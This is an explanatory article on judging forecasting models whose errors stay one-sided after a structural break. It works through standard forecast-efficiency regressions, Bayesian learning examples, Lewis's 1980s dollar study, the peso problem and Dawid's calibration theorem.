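# Telling rational learning from miscalibration when a model's predictions stay biased after a structural break

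## The auditor's question and the terms it needs

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a series of data. It can happen when a central bank adopts a new policy or a lender starts serving a different kind of customer. Forecasts built on data from before the break tend to be wrong after it, often in the same direction for a long time. Economists have had formal tests for one-sided forecast errors since the 1960s. It is harder to judge a forecaster from these errors, because one that handles evidence well can make them too.

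Suppose a model forecasts inflation one quarter ahead. For years inflation has hovered around 2%. Then it jumps and settles around 5%, and eight quarters later an auditor looks at the record.

| Quarter after the break | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (%) | 5.1 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Forecast (%) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
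| Error (points) | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

An auditor who finds that all of a model's forecasts were too low must decide whether to repair it. Banks routinely face this decision. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued jointly in April 2026, treats "persistent deviations" beyond a bank's own thresholds as possible grounds for adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model.

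Correcting the bias by adding the average past error, about 1.5 points, to each new forecast would do harm here. The model has been moving its forecast about a fifth of the way toward each new outcome, so its next forecast will be about 4.5%. Adding 1.5 points makes it 6%, which is a point too high. If the model had instead repeated 2% every quarter, its average error would have been 3 points, and adding 3 points would have removed the bias. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) state in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* that this kind of correction improves future forecasts provided that the process and the forecasting method both stay the same.

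Real records are messier. In November 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would be 3.4% a year later, but it was 10.8%. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) compares that forecast with the outcomes, and it was too low in all thirteen quarters to the end of 2024. Those thirteen errors all come from one forecast, but the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) also describes its medium-term forecasts of inflation and wage growth after 2022 as "repeatedly too low". Bank staff attribute about half of the peak error in the August 2021 forecast to energy prices that rose after they made it. They leave open whether firms and workers have permanently changed how they set prices and wages.

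### Errors, bias and calibration

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. Calculating it can require choosing which version of the outcome to use, because statistical offices revise their figures. Abiry and colleagues use the figures published thirteen quarters after the forecast quarter, when most revisions to GDP have been made.

Bias is a nonzero average forecast error over a stated period. The Bank of England reports that its two-year-ahead inflation forecasts were too low by an average of 1.6 percentage points over 2015–25, 0.1 points over 2015–19, and 3.9 points over 2022–25. A critic and a defender of the Bank could each choose a period that supports their view.

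Calibration applies to forecasts given as probabilities. A model is well calibrated if the events it gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. Suppose a model gives 90% to each of 100 events and 10% to each of another 100, and 70 of the first group and 30 of the second happen. The model is badly calibrated, because the events it gives 90% happen only 70% of the time. But it has no bias, because its probabilities add up to 100 and 100 events happen. An auditor who checks only the average error will miss the miscalibration.

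A regime is a period during which the data-generating process stays the same, so a structural break is the border between two regimes. Forecasters rarely see the border when they cross it. They see a surprising number and have to judge what it means, and here Bayes' rule comes in. A prior is the set of probabilities a forecaster holds before seeing the evidence in question. For a hypothesis H and new data D, the rule is

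P(H given D) = P(D given H) × P(H) / P(D)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance to a lasting move in inflation this quarter. Inflation then comes in at 5.1%, a reading twenty times more likely after such a move than under the old regime. Bayes' rule raises the 2% to 29%, so a forecaster who weighs the reading correctly still thinks the old regime is more likely to have continued than not.

The auditor wants to know whether a rational learner or a defect produced the table above. A rational learner here means one that updates by Bayes' rule from a prior that was defensible when it was held. A defect is a fault that makes predictions worse than they could have been, given a defensible prior and the information available at the time.

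### Four checks of forecast errors

Economists have a standard set of four checks for this. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) applies all four to two sets of American forecasts. One is the average forecast of the three-month Treasury bill rate in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll, for 1981–2019. The other is the Congressional Budget Office's GDP growth forecasts for 1976–2019.

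The outcome h periods after date t is y(t+h), and the forecast of it made at t is F(t, t+h). The error is e(t+h) = y(t+h) − F(t, t+h). In each regression below, α and β are numbers to estimate, and u is what the regression leaves unexplained.

The simplest check is the mean error:

e(t+h) = α + u

A forecaster passes if α differs from zero by no more than sampling noise. The Treasury bill forecasts fail because they were too high by an average of 0.18 points one quarter ahead and 0.70 points four quarters ahead.

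Next comes autocorrelation, the tendency of one error to resemble the one before:

e(t+h) = α + β e(t) + u

Here e(t) is the error on the forecast for date t, which the forecaster knew when making the new forecast. Forecasts pass the test only if α = 0 and β = 0, because a known mistake should not predict the next one. For the Treasury bill forecasts, β is 0.30 at one quarter, though the evidence that it differs from zero is weak. In the invented case, β is about 0.7.

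The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression relates outcomes to forecasts:

y(t+h) = α + β F(t, t+h) + u

Passing the test requires α = 0 and β = 1, so that when the forecast rises by a point, the outcome rises by a point on average. For the budget office's GDP forecasts, β is close to zero three years ahead and −0.42 four years ahead, so at four years higher forecast growth went with lower actual growth. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) applied the same test to quarterly surveys running from 1968 and got results "very unfavorable" to the inflation forecasts, which had tended to be too low.

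Mincer and Zarnowitz also used the regression to split the mean squared error into parts:

mean squared error = (mean error)² + (1 − β)² × variance of F + variance of u

In the invented case, β is roughly zero because the forecasts rose while inflation did not change. The mean error accounts for 77% of the squared error, the slope for 22%, and unexplained noise for 1%. With hindsight, 99% of the model's squared error was avoidable, but the correction relies on knowing that inflation would stay at 5%, which nobody knew in the first quarter.

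The Coibion-Gorodnichenko regression relates errors to forecast revisions:

e(t+h) = α + β [F(t, t+h) − F(t−1, t+h)] + u

The term in brackets is the revision, which is the change in the forecast for the same future period from one date to the next. Passing again requires α = 0 and β = 0. If β is positive, outcomes tend to be higher than the forecast even after the forecaster has raised it. The revision was in the right direction but too small, which economists call under-reaction. If β is negative, the revision went too far, which is called over-reaction.

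The size of β also shows how incomplete each revision is. If each revision covers a share g of the distance between the old forecast and the best one available, then β is (1 − g)/g, the number of points still to be covered for every point of revision. *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2010) estimates β at 1.23 for average US inflation forecasts over 1969–2010. On this reading, forecasters covered about 45% of the distance at each revision.

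The invented case has only eight observations, so a single quarter can change the verdict. Suppose the model's forecast is the same for every future quarter, so that its revisions are the changes from one quarter to the next in the table's forecast row. Over quarters two to eight, β is a little above 3, which clearly indicates under-reaction. Adding the first quarter, when the break had occurred but the model had not yet revised its forecast, lowers β almost to zero.

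### Two assumptions in one test

All four checks rest on assumptions about the forecaster. A minor one is that the forecaster wants to minimize mean squared error. A central bank that fears unexpectedly high inflation more than unexpectedly low inflation might bias its forecasts upward on purpose. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, argues that evaluations should allow for such preferences.

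The two most important assumptions behind the checks are that the forecaster makes good use of information and that it knows the process generating the data, including the numerical values of its parameters. Farmer and colleagues call this a joint hypothesis. A check can reject the two assumptions together, but it can't show which one is false.

The knowledge assumption may be approximately true in a long, stable regime, but a break makes it false. The forecaster doesn't know that inflation now centres on 5%, so even if it uses its information perfectly, it can fail all four checks while it learns what has changed. Coroneo notes that forecasts that were rational before a break can look inefficient after it.

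The model in the earlier example moves a fifth of the way toward each outcome. Whether that step is sensible depends on the evidence the forecaster had before the break. If most earlier inflation surprises had faded within a few quarters, a fifth was reasonable, and a larger step would have overreacted to temporary changes. If most had lasted, a fifth was too small and the model had a defect. The eight errors are identical in both cases, so no statistic computed from them alone can tell the cases apart, however large the sample of similar episodes.

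Economists disagree about which assumption usually fails. Coibion and Gorodnichenko keep rationality and drop full information. In their account, forecasters either update only occasionally or observe the economy with noise. Farmer and colleagues find this hard to believe of professionals, who follow the news daily and can look up the exact Treasury bill rate. They think forecasters see the data well enough but don't know the process that generates it. Coibion and Gorodnichenko had already raised an objection to explanations of this type. If forecasters use different models, those with better models should consistently beat the average, and in practice hardly anyone does. This is a good objection to the idea that some forecasters understand the economy and others don't, but it is much weaker if they are all ignorant of the same thing, which is more likely just after a break.

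### What can be wrong with a forecaster

The most obvious defect is not updating at all. The model keeps forecasting 2% while inflation runs at 5%, and the error stays as large as the break. Updating too slowly is harder to spot because the errors do shrink, but later than the evidence warranted. Updating too fast can look good just after a break, because a model that jumps to the latest number soon catches up. But in calm periods, the same model needlessly shifts its forecast after every small fluctuation.

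Researchers have found both faults in real forecasts but disagree about which is typical. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual forecasters typically over-react to news while the average of their forecasts under-reacts. The economist Jeff Fuhrer, however, found significant under-reaction in individual answers from three surveys. An auditor should therefore be careful about applying results from survey averages to a single model.

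Overconfidence is a different kind of fault. An overconfident model gives ranges that are too narrow or probabilities too close to 0 and 1, as in the calibration example, though its central forecasts may be good. Overconfidence can also cause slow updating, because a forecaster too sure of the old regime will dismiss early signs of a new one.

Faulty inputs can also bias predictions, even if the model itself is sound. The Bank of England notes that shrinking samples in the UK's Labour Force Survey have made labour market statistics more volatile and uncertain. It also takes the future path of gas prices as given when it forecasts, and the path behind its August 2021 forecast was 77% below the actual price a year later. Whether that was a defect depends on whether a better path was available in August 2021. Large shocks that happen to fall in the same direction can also produce bias without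 any fault in the model or its inputs. The Bank's statistical benchmark models, run on the same real-time data, showed a similar pattern of bias in wages and inflation after 2020.

### Frozen models and the systems around them

A frozen model is one whose parameters stay fixed after estimation. It cannot learn about a break, though its forecasts may still change. Suppose a model forecasts next quarter's inflation as 2 + 0.5 × (latest inflation − 2). When inflation settles at 5%, the forecast rises to 3.5% and stays there, 1.5 points too low for as long as the new regime lasts. The adjusting model in the table had almost exactly the same average error, but its errors were shrinking toward zero.

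In this example, the model's estimate of current conditions changes, but its account of how inflation behaves does not. Farmer and colleagues build the same separation into their simulated forecasters for 2009–15, when US interest rates were stuck near zero. The forecasters keep revising their estimate of where rates stand but stop revising the parameters that govern how rates move.

The question of whether a learner is rational applies to the system around a frozen model, meaning the people and procedures that decide when to re-estimate the model and on which data. It makes little sense to ask whether the frozen model itself is a rational learner. For example, Bank of England staff re-estimate the parameters of their benchmark models every quarter, using only the data available at that date. The procedure as a whole can therefore learn, even though each version of a model is frozen for three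 months.

An auditor who finds that a model is retrained on schedule has ruled out only the crudest defect on the list, because the model may still learn poorly from new data. Some of these benchmarks use all the data since 1997. Two years after a break in late 2021, the new regime would supply less than a tenth of that sample, so a procedure that weighted every quarter equally would still be fitting mostly the old regime.

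## How rational learning produces errors in one direction

In the earlier inflation example, Bayes' rule required the forecaster to keep leaning toward the old regime after one surprising reading. If the break was real, the forecaster will forecast too low next quarter, and probably again the quarter after, by a smaller amount. A case with only two possible processes shows where this bias comes from and how fast it fades.

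Each observation x is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Its mean is 0 under the old process and 1 under the new one. The forecaster knows this and the date of the possible break, but not whether the break happened. Its prior probability of a break is 5%.

Let p be the forecaster's current probability that the new process is running. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error weights the two means by their probabilities:

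forecast = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If the break did happen, outcomes average 1, and the average error at that point is

bias = 1 − p

For any two processes, the bias equals the probability the forecaster still assigns to the old process times the difference between the two means. The bias keeps the same sign until the forecaster is certain of the break, and no finite amount of noisy data justifies certainty.

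Bayes' rule is easiest to follow here in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Each observation changes them by the logarithm of how much likelier it was under the new process than under the old. For these two normal distributions that comes to

new log-odds = old log-odds + (x − 0.5)

The 5% prior gives log-odds of −2.94. After a real break x averages 1, so the log-odds rise by 0.5 per observation on average and reach zero, or even odds, after about six observations. Because of noise, about 31% of observations from the new process fall below 0.5, and each of those moves a rational learner back toward believing the old regime still holds.

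| Observations since the break | Average log-odds | Forecast on the average path | Bias on the average path | Mean bias over many such breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.94 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | −1.94 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 4 | −0.94 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 2.06 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The last two columns differ because the average path describes a forecaster whose evidence is exactly typical at every step, which makes it smoother than any real path. Some forecasters get misleading data early and are still far behind after ten observations, which raises the mean bias at that point to 0.28. After twenty observations the mean bias is still 0.07, although the average path has almost reached 1. An auditor who treats the average path as the limit of what a rational learner may do will wrongly flag many rational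 learners that happened to get misleading data.

The speed of learning depends on the size of the shift relative to the noise. For a shift d and noise with standard deviation σ, the log-odds rise by d²/(2σ²) per observation on average. Halving the shift cuts the evidence per observation to a quarter, so the wait for even odds grows from six observations to about 24. With small shifts and quarterly data, learning can take decades.

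While this learner catches up, its true Mincer-Zarnowitz slope is 0, about the same as for the inflation model in the earlier example. A defective learner can look much the same. Suppose a forecaster has the same 5% prior but gives each observation only half the weight it should. Its log-odds rise by 0.25 per observation, so it reaches even odds after about twelve observations, as does a rational learner that started with a prior of 0.3%. Their average paths separate only later. After twenty observations, the underweighting forecaster still has a bias of 0.11, while the rational learner has a bias of 0.015. With only one noisy episode to look at, an auditor would struggle to tell the two apart, and the argument would depend on whether 0.3% was a defensible prior.

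### Unknown dates and unknown levels

Forecasters seldom know when a break might have come, or what the world looks like after it. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, give an exact method for both problems. It tracks the run length, meaning the time since the last break. At each new observation there are only two possibilities. Either the current run grows by one, or a break has just happened and the run length drops to zero. The method works as follows:

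1. For every possible run length, compute how likely the new observation was, using only the data from that run.
2. Multiply by the probability that the run continued, and move the result to the next run length up.
3. Multiply by the probability of a break instead, and add up the results at run length zero.
4. Rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.
5. Forecast with the average of the forecasts for all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

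The forecaster has to supply the probability of a break at each step. In the simplest version, this probability is a constant 1/λ, so breaks come every λ observations on average. Adams and MacKay set λ at 250 for measurements from drilling a well and for daily returns on the Dow Jones index. They set it at 1,000 for weekly data on coal-mining disasters, or one break about every nineteen years.

The assumed break rate has a large effect on how long the errors last. Suppose, in the earlier example of a shift from 0 to 1, that the two means are still known but the single break can come at any time. Just before the break, the forecaster is sure that the old process is still running, and then gets typical evidence. A forecaster who assumes a break rate of 5% per observation first considers a break more likely than not at the fifth observation after it. With a rate of 1% this takes eight observations,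 and with 0.1% it takes twelve. All three forecasters apply Bayes' rule perfectly, and an auditor can't call the quickest one better without some evidence on how often breaks occur.

Uncertainty about the new level is a second source of bias. Suppose the forecaster knows that a break has happened, and its prior for the new level is centred on 0 with standard deviation 1. After n observations averaging 1, its best estimate of the level is n/(n + 1), which is too low by 0.2 after four observations and by 0.1 after nine. This bias comes from where the prior is centred, so a prior centred above 1 would have made the forecasts too high.

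This kind of learner should also become less certain after a break. In the well-drilling data, Adams and MacKay's forecast ranges widened right after each break because the method had few relevant observations. In the two-process example, uncertainty peaks when the forecaster considers both processes equally likely, and the standard deviation it assigns to the next outcome is then 1.12 instead of 1. If a model's central forecast lags after a break but its ranges stay as narrow as before, the model is less likely to be learning rationally.

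### Gradual drift

Some processes change a little all the time. The usual model for this has a hidden level that takes a small random step each period, and observations that equal the level plus noise. The best forecaster for it is the Kalman filter, a standard method from control engineering, which here reduces to one line:

new forecast = old forecast + K × (outcome − old forecast)

The gain K is the share of each error that the forecaster treats as a lasting change. Once the filter has settled down, K depends only on the ratio of the variance of the steps to the variance of the noise:

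variance of steps / variance of noise = K² / (1 − K)

Moving a fifth of the way toward each outcome, a gain of 0.2, is exactly right if the variance of the steps is one twentieth of the variance of the noise. An auditor can estimate that ratio from data before the break to check whether the gain was sensible.

If the level jumps once by 1, a filter with a gain of 0.2 has an average bias of 0.8 after one observation, 0.41 after four and 0.11 after ten. The bias shrinks by a fifth with each observation. The two-process learner's average bias shrinks slowly at first, then quickly as the evidence comes to favor the new process. So a bias that shrinks slowly and then quickly need not mean that someone repaired the model halfway through.

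The filter forecasts better than the two-process learner in this episode but worse in calm periods. With a constant level and noise of standard deviation 1, its forecasts vary around the true level with a standard deviation of about 0.33. If the level instead rises by 0.1 every period and the filter allows only for random steps, its forecasts eventually run 0.5 too low (the trend divided by the gain) for as long as the trend lasts. More data won't remove this bias, because the model is misspecified.

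If a forecaster instead assumes that the level never changes, its gain after n observations is 1/n, so it weights all past data equally. This forecaster also follows Bayes' rule, but from a prior that rules out breaks. Whether to call it rational depends only on whether anyone could defend that prior.

### Learning about the dollar in the early 1980s

*Changing Beliefs and Systematic Rational Forecast Errors with Evidence from Foreign Exchange* (Lewis, 1989) is the best-known attempt to measure this kind of bias in a real market. In the early 1980s, forecasters in surveys kept predicting a weaker dollar than materialized. Forward exchange rates, the prices agreed today for currency delivered later, also implied a weaker dollar. Some economists took this as proof that the market was irrational. Lewis asked how much of the error rational traders would have made if they were learning about a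 shift in American demand for money.

US demand for money shifted upward in the early 1980s. The velocity of money, which is spending divided by the money stock, had grown by about 3.4% a year from 1947 to 1981. It then fell from the autumn of 1981 through 1986, as people held more money than the standard equations predicted. The Federal Reserve's operating procedure at the time did not let the money supply rise enough to meet all of the extra demand, and higher demand with limited supply strengthens a currency. The shift seems to have surprised the Federal Reserve, which makes it plausible that it surprised traders too.

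In the model, the exchange rate depends on current conditions, including money demand, and on the rate that traders expect next:

s = n − z + a × (expected change in s)

Here s is the logarithm of the price of foreign currency in dollars, so a lower s means a stronger dollar. Money demand is z, other influences are n, and a measures how strongly expectations affect today's rate. The growth of z has an average of δ(old) or δ(new), and traders use Bayes' rule to judge which. While they learn, they under-predict the dollar for two reasons, and Lewis's formula for the bias in any month adds them up:

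bias = P(old) × [u(old) − u(new)] + (1 + a) × [δ(new) − δ(old)] × change in P(new)

The term u(old) is the part of the month's money growth that would count as temporary noise if the old equation still held, and u(new) is the same under the new equation. The first product is the bias in the running example: traders treat too much of the growth as noise. The second arises because the exchange rate reflects traders' beliefs, so the dollar jumps whenever they raise the probability of the new regime. They could not have foreseen the jump, because on their own information the probability was as likely to fall as to rise. Faster learning shrinks the first product and enlarges the second, so it does not always reduce the average error over a short period.

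Lewis estimated the money-demand equation on monthly data from 1973 to mid-1984. Its constant term rose from −0.30 before October 1981 to 0.36 afterwards, and a statistical test strongly rejected the hypothesis that it had stayed the same. Lewis assumed that the market had practically finished learning by July 1984, when academic studies were starting to take account of the shift. Lewis therefore set the traders' probability of the old regime at 0.1% or 1% for that month, rather than picking a prior, and ran Bayes' rule backwards through the data to get the probability in every earlier month.

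The implied starting probability of a new regime was below 1%, and it stayed near zero through most of 1982. It then rose unevenly. With the 0.1% endpoint, it was 55% in February 1983, 11% in April, 73% in July and 97% in August.

| What Lewis assumed | Average under-prediction of the dollar (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Known new equation, a = 0.8 | 0.42 to 0.50 |
| Known new equation, a = 14 | 0.71 to 0.77 |
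| Unknown new equation, a = 0.8 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| Unknown new equation, a = 14 | 0.57 to 1.05 |
| Actual error of the forward rate, German mark | 0.95 |
| Actual error of the forward rate, British pound | 1.08 |

The paper's headline result, that learning accounts for about half of the forward market's under-prediction, comes from the rows with a = 0.8. Lewis chose that value to be conservative, and it probably is. It came from studies that had not adjusted annual figures to monthly data, and one critic of those studies had proposed 100, with 14 as a lower bound. In the version with a known new equation, learning explains the whole error against the mark when a is about 24 to 26. Because the formula is linear in a, a value of 100 would imply an under-prediction of roughly 2.5 points, more than twice the actual error. Depending on a, learning could therefore account for anywhere from somewhat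 less than half of the error to far more than all of it.

The results also depend on what traders are assumed to have known. The known-equation version uses parameters estimated with data up to June 1984, which nobody had in 1982. In the other version, traders start with no knowledge of the new equation and learn it month by month. Working backwards from an endpoint in this version gave the absurd result that traders would have needed to assign an 86% probability to a new regime in the last quarter of 1981. Lewis instead tried starting probabilities of 50% and 1%. By June 1984 these had risen to 73% and 2.6%, so the market had not finished learning in either case.

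The month-to-month timing of the errors gives the theory little support. For the known-equation version with the values of a in the table, the correlation between the implied and actual errors is between 0.01 and 0.09, calculated from the variances and covariances that Lewis reports. Lewis warns that such measures are biased toward zero here because the implied errors die out within the sample by construction. Even so, the model matches the average size of the errors far better than their pattern. Because the calculation assumes that traders learned rationally, it can show that their errors were compatible with rational learning but not that they learned that way.

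Lewis notes a bigger problem at the end of the paper, which is that errors from learning about one shift should fade, but the market's errors did not. *Puzzles in International Financial Markets* (Lewis, 1995) returns to this problem with the Fama regression, which relates the change in the exchange rate to the forward premium, the gap between the forward rate and today's rate. If traders forecast well and ask no extra return for risk, the slope should be 1. Learning can push it below 1, and in a simple case it does so as long as traders think the old regime is more likely than not. Once they favour the new regime, the effect changes sign and then disappears. The estimated slopes should therefore have moved toward 1 by the late 1980s, but they were significantly negative and further from 1 than before.

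The forecasting errors appear to have been real, although a risk premium could also explain the slopes without any errors. *Puzzles in International Financial Markets* reports a comparison of survey forecasts with forward rates. In every survey where the slope was negative, forecast errors were large enough to account for it, and the risk premium usually contributed little. Learning about money demand explains at most some of these errors.

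### The peso problem

Rational forecasters can also be wrong in one direction because they allow for a break that has not yet happened. In the early 1970s, Mexican interest rates were well above American ones, although the peso had been fixed against the dollar for many years. A lender who looked only at the record would have concluded that the market was persistently too pessimistic about the peso. Milton Friedman reportedly attributed the gap to the market's fear of a devaluation. In 1976 Mexico let the peso float, and it lost 46% of its value. Economists call this kind of situation a peso problem.

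Suppose traders give a 2% chance each month to a 40% devaluation. Their average forecast is a fall of 0.8%. In every month without a devaluation the peso does 0.8 points better than forecast, and in the month of the devaluation it does 39.2 points worse. Over many months these errors average to zero. But there is a 62% chance of no devaluation in two years, and an auditor of that period would then find 24 errors of the same sign and size. In *The ‘peso problem’ in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*, Krasker (1980) argued on these grounds that the standard tests of forward markets are not always valid when there is a small chance of a large change, and used the German hyperinflation as the example.

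As with learning, the bias is a probability times the difference between two forecasts, but here it is the probability of a future regime. Identifying the current regime therefore does not by itself remove the bias. *Puzzles in International Financial Markets* points out that if the market is rational, the shift must eventually come. This provides the main check on the explanation, since over a long enough record, feared changes should happen about as often as forecasters expected.

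A forecaster can defend almost any bias by saying that the forecasts allowed for an event that didn't happen, and an auditor will find this hard to refute with a short sample. The defence is much more believable if the forecaster wrote down the event and its probability beforehand, or if there is separate evidence that people feared the event. There was some evidence of this for the dollar, since option prices in the 1980s included a charge for the risk of a sharp move.

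The defence should also weaken with time. Suppose traders are unsure of the monthly risk, and their prior carries as much weight as 50 months of data with one devaluation. After ten more years without a devaluation, their estimate should fall from 2% to about 0.6%, and the monthly error from 0.8 points to 0.24, unless news arrives that makes a devaluation more likely. If the forecaster's errors stay at 0.8 points throughout those ten years, anyone defending its forecasts as rational should be able to identify that news.

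### Calibrated in expectation and biased in fact

By their own probabilities, all these learners are unbiased. Under the 5% prior, the break happens in 50 of every 1,000 histories the forecaster considers possible. After ten observations, the forecasts are too low by 0.28 on average in those 50 histories and too high by about 0.015 in the other 950, so the errors cancel across the full set. The forecaster's probabilities are also calibrated. For example, the new process is running in 30% of the histories in which the forecaster gives it a 30% probability. An auditor called in after a break, however, sees only one of the 50 histories in which forecasts are too low on average.

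Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved a stronger result about a single long history. Each day, a forecaster gives a probability for an event and then learns the outcome. Someone selects days for a test, using any rule that decides whether to include a day only from what the forecaster knew before that day's outcome. The forecaster must assign probability one to the claim that, if the rule selects infinitely many days, the gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency of the event on those days shrinks to zero.

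Dawid's proof treats errors like winnings in a fair game, because by the forecaster's own probabilities, each error has an expected value of zero given everything known at the time. Dawid weights the errors so that later ones count for less and shows that the variance of the weighted sum stays bounded. The weighted sum therefore converges, which implies that the unweighted average error goes to zero. The argument also works for quantities such as temperature or inflation, provided their variance stays bounded.

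This guarantee does not cover the months after a break, for three reasons. First, it concerns the long-run average, in which a bias that lasts for twenty observations vanishes. Second, it holds with probability one only according to the forecaster, who may be wrong about what is possible. Third, the forecaster's model may be misspecified. Dawid shows that the forecasts will in fact become calibrated, under mild conditions, if the forecaster's set of models includes the true process and the prior rules out none of the models, but this result does not extend to misspecified models.

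The remaining reason is how auditors choose their data. Nobody could have selected "the eight quarters after the break" at the time, because nobody knew there had been a break. Dawid's theorem excludes selections that depend on later knowledge, since anyone can make a good forecaster look bad by picking the days it was wrong. "The eight quarters after any surprise of more than two standard deviations" is a fair selection. Over many such episodes, a rational learner with a good prior should show no bias, because some surprises turn out to be breaks and others fade.

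The theorem has a consequence that troubled Dawid. Suppose 80% of outcomes over many days lie above the forecaster's stated medians. A forecaster that obeys the laws of probability must attribute this to chance, however long it goes on, because it has already assigned permanent miscalibration a probability of zero. If it corrects its forecasts to match the record, it contradicts its own earlier probabilities. Dawid thought it should correct them anyway. He wanted forecasters to treat their own probabilities as tentatively as people who run a statistical system for medical diagnosis treat that system. They never regard it as infallible, and they change or discard it once its predictions clearly conflict with reality.

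No prior is so broad that it never needs such a correction, as Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. For any forecaster, one can construct a world in which the true chance of rain always differs from the forecast. The chance might be 80% on days when the forecast is 30%, and 20% on days when it is 80%. Such a world is contrived, but the proof means that every learner, however flexible, treats some possibilities as more likely than others and will predict badly in a world to which it gave too little weight.

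Joseph Kadane, in a published comment on Dawid's article, complained that it did not say what finite run of events should persuade anyone that a forecaster is miscalibrated. Dawid's result holds in the limit, so it doesn't settle how to judge eight quarters of forecasts. But an auditor can judge a short record using the forecaster's own probabilities. If the forecaster gave a break a 5% chance and the break came, the auditor shouldn't make much of it. If it gave 5% on six separate and unrelated occasions and three of the breaks came, the chance of a record at least that bad was about 1 in 450, and it becomes very hard to accept that the forecaster was learning rationally from a sound prior.

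## How long rational errors can last

Continued learning can explain why a forecaster's errors keep the same sign, but in the examples so far it does so only for a fairly short time. The two-process learner loses most of its bias within twenty observations, and Lewis's currency traders, if they knew the new money-demand equation, needed less than two years to become confident of the new regime. Results like these suggested that rational learning could not explain errors lasting for decades.

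Farmer and colleagues (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2024) argue that a rational learner's errors can last a long time. How long the learner needs depends on what it has to learn. Every observation carries information about the current level of a series, but learning how persistent the series' movements are takes long stretches of data.

### Forty years of forecasts that were too high

Their main case is the three-month Treasury bill rate, y. The learner believes that the rate is the sum of two parts it cannot observe separately:

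y(t) = μ(t) + x(t)

μ(t) = μ(t−1) + permanent shock

x(t) = ρ × x(t−1) + temporary shock

Here μ is the long-run level of the rate and x is a temporary departure from it, of which a share ρ survives from each quarter to the next. A second parameter, γ, is the share of the shocks' total variance that comes from permanent shocks. If the learner knew the parameters and both parts, its forecast for h quarters ahead would be

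forecast = μ(t) + ρ^h × x(t)

Suppose the long-run level is 8% and the rate has fallen to 5%. The forecast for a year ahead is 7.0% if ρ is 0.76 and 5.6% if ρ is 0.95. A learner that uses 0.76 when the true value is 0.95 will therefore forecast about 1.4 points too high on average, and it will forecast too high again whenever the rate falls below its long-run level.

Farmer and colleagues start their learner in the second quarter of 1951, just after the Federal Reserve stopped holding rates down to help finance government debt. The learner updates by Bayes' rule on the history of the rate alone, and from 1961 it forecasts using the data available at each date. Its prior for ρ has a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.07, which implies that half of a temporary movement fades within about eight months. Its prior for γ has a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so it initially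 treats most surprises in interest rates as temporary.

Rates then climbed until the early 1980s and fell for most of the following decades. The learner underestimated how persistent both movements were. Until the early 1980s, its estimates of the long-run level were lower than those it later made for the same dates with hindsight, and for most of the time after that they were higher. The survey forecasts begin in 1981, so they cover only the fall. The learner's four-quarter forecasts were too high by 0.51 points on average, and the survey's were too high by 0.70.

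The learner fails the other standard checks much as the survey does. Its one-quarter-ahead errors have an autocorrelation of 0.36, against 0.30 in the survey, and its Mincer-Zarnowitz slope at four quarters is 0.84, against 0.86. It under-reacts somewhat more than the survey. The median individual forecaster overpredicted by 0.62 points at four quarters, so averaging across forecasters did not create the bias.

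The same exercise is less convincing for the Congressional Budget Office's GDP forecasts. The learner reproduces the strange negative slope at four years (−0.38, against the budget office's −0.42), but its two-year forecasts are too high by 1.65 points on average, compared with 0.27 for the budget office's.

### How the prior shapes the errors

The true ρ and γ are unknown for actual interest rates, so Farmer and colleagues also simulated rates from the two-part model with parameters they chose. They gave the learner a prior centred on, below or above the true values, and in each case ran 500 samples of 275 quarters, the length of the actual series from 1951 to 2019. For the prior centred above the true values, they had to use lower true values, because a ρ of 0.95 leaves little room above it.

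| Prior | True ρ and γ | Prior's most likely ρ and γ | Autocorrelation of errors, 1 quarter | Coibion-Gorodnichenko β, 3 quarters | Mincer-Zarnowitz β, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on the truth | 0.95, 0.30 | 0.95, 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| Below the truth | 0.95, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Above the truth | 0.10, 0.01 | 0.95, 0.30 | −0.34 | −0.53 | 0.35 |
| Actual survey | unknown | unknown | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

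A learner that underestimates persistence treats lasting changes as temporary and revises too little, so its next error tends to have the same sign. A learner that overestimates persistence over-reacts to temporary movements, so its errors tend to switch sign when those movements fade. Anyone who attributes a long run of one-sided errors in a model like this to the prior therefore has to show that the forecaster had good reason to expect changes to fade.

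The last column shows that, on samples of this length, a good learner should be expected to produce a Mincer-Zarnowitz slope somewhat below 1. Even with a prior centred on the truth, the average slope at four quarters is 0.83, and 53% of those simulated samples gave a lower slope than the survey's 0.86. The standard test nevertheless finds 0.86 significantly below 1, so its result should be treated with caution.

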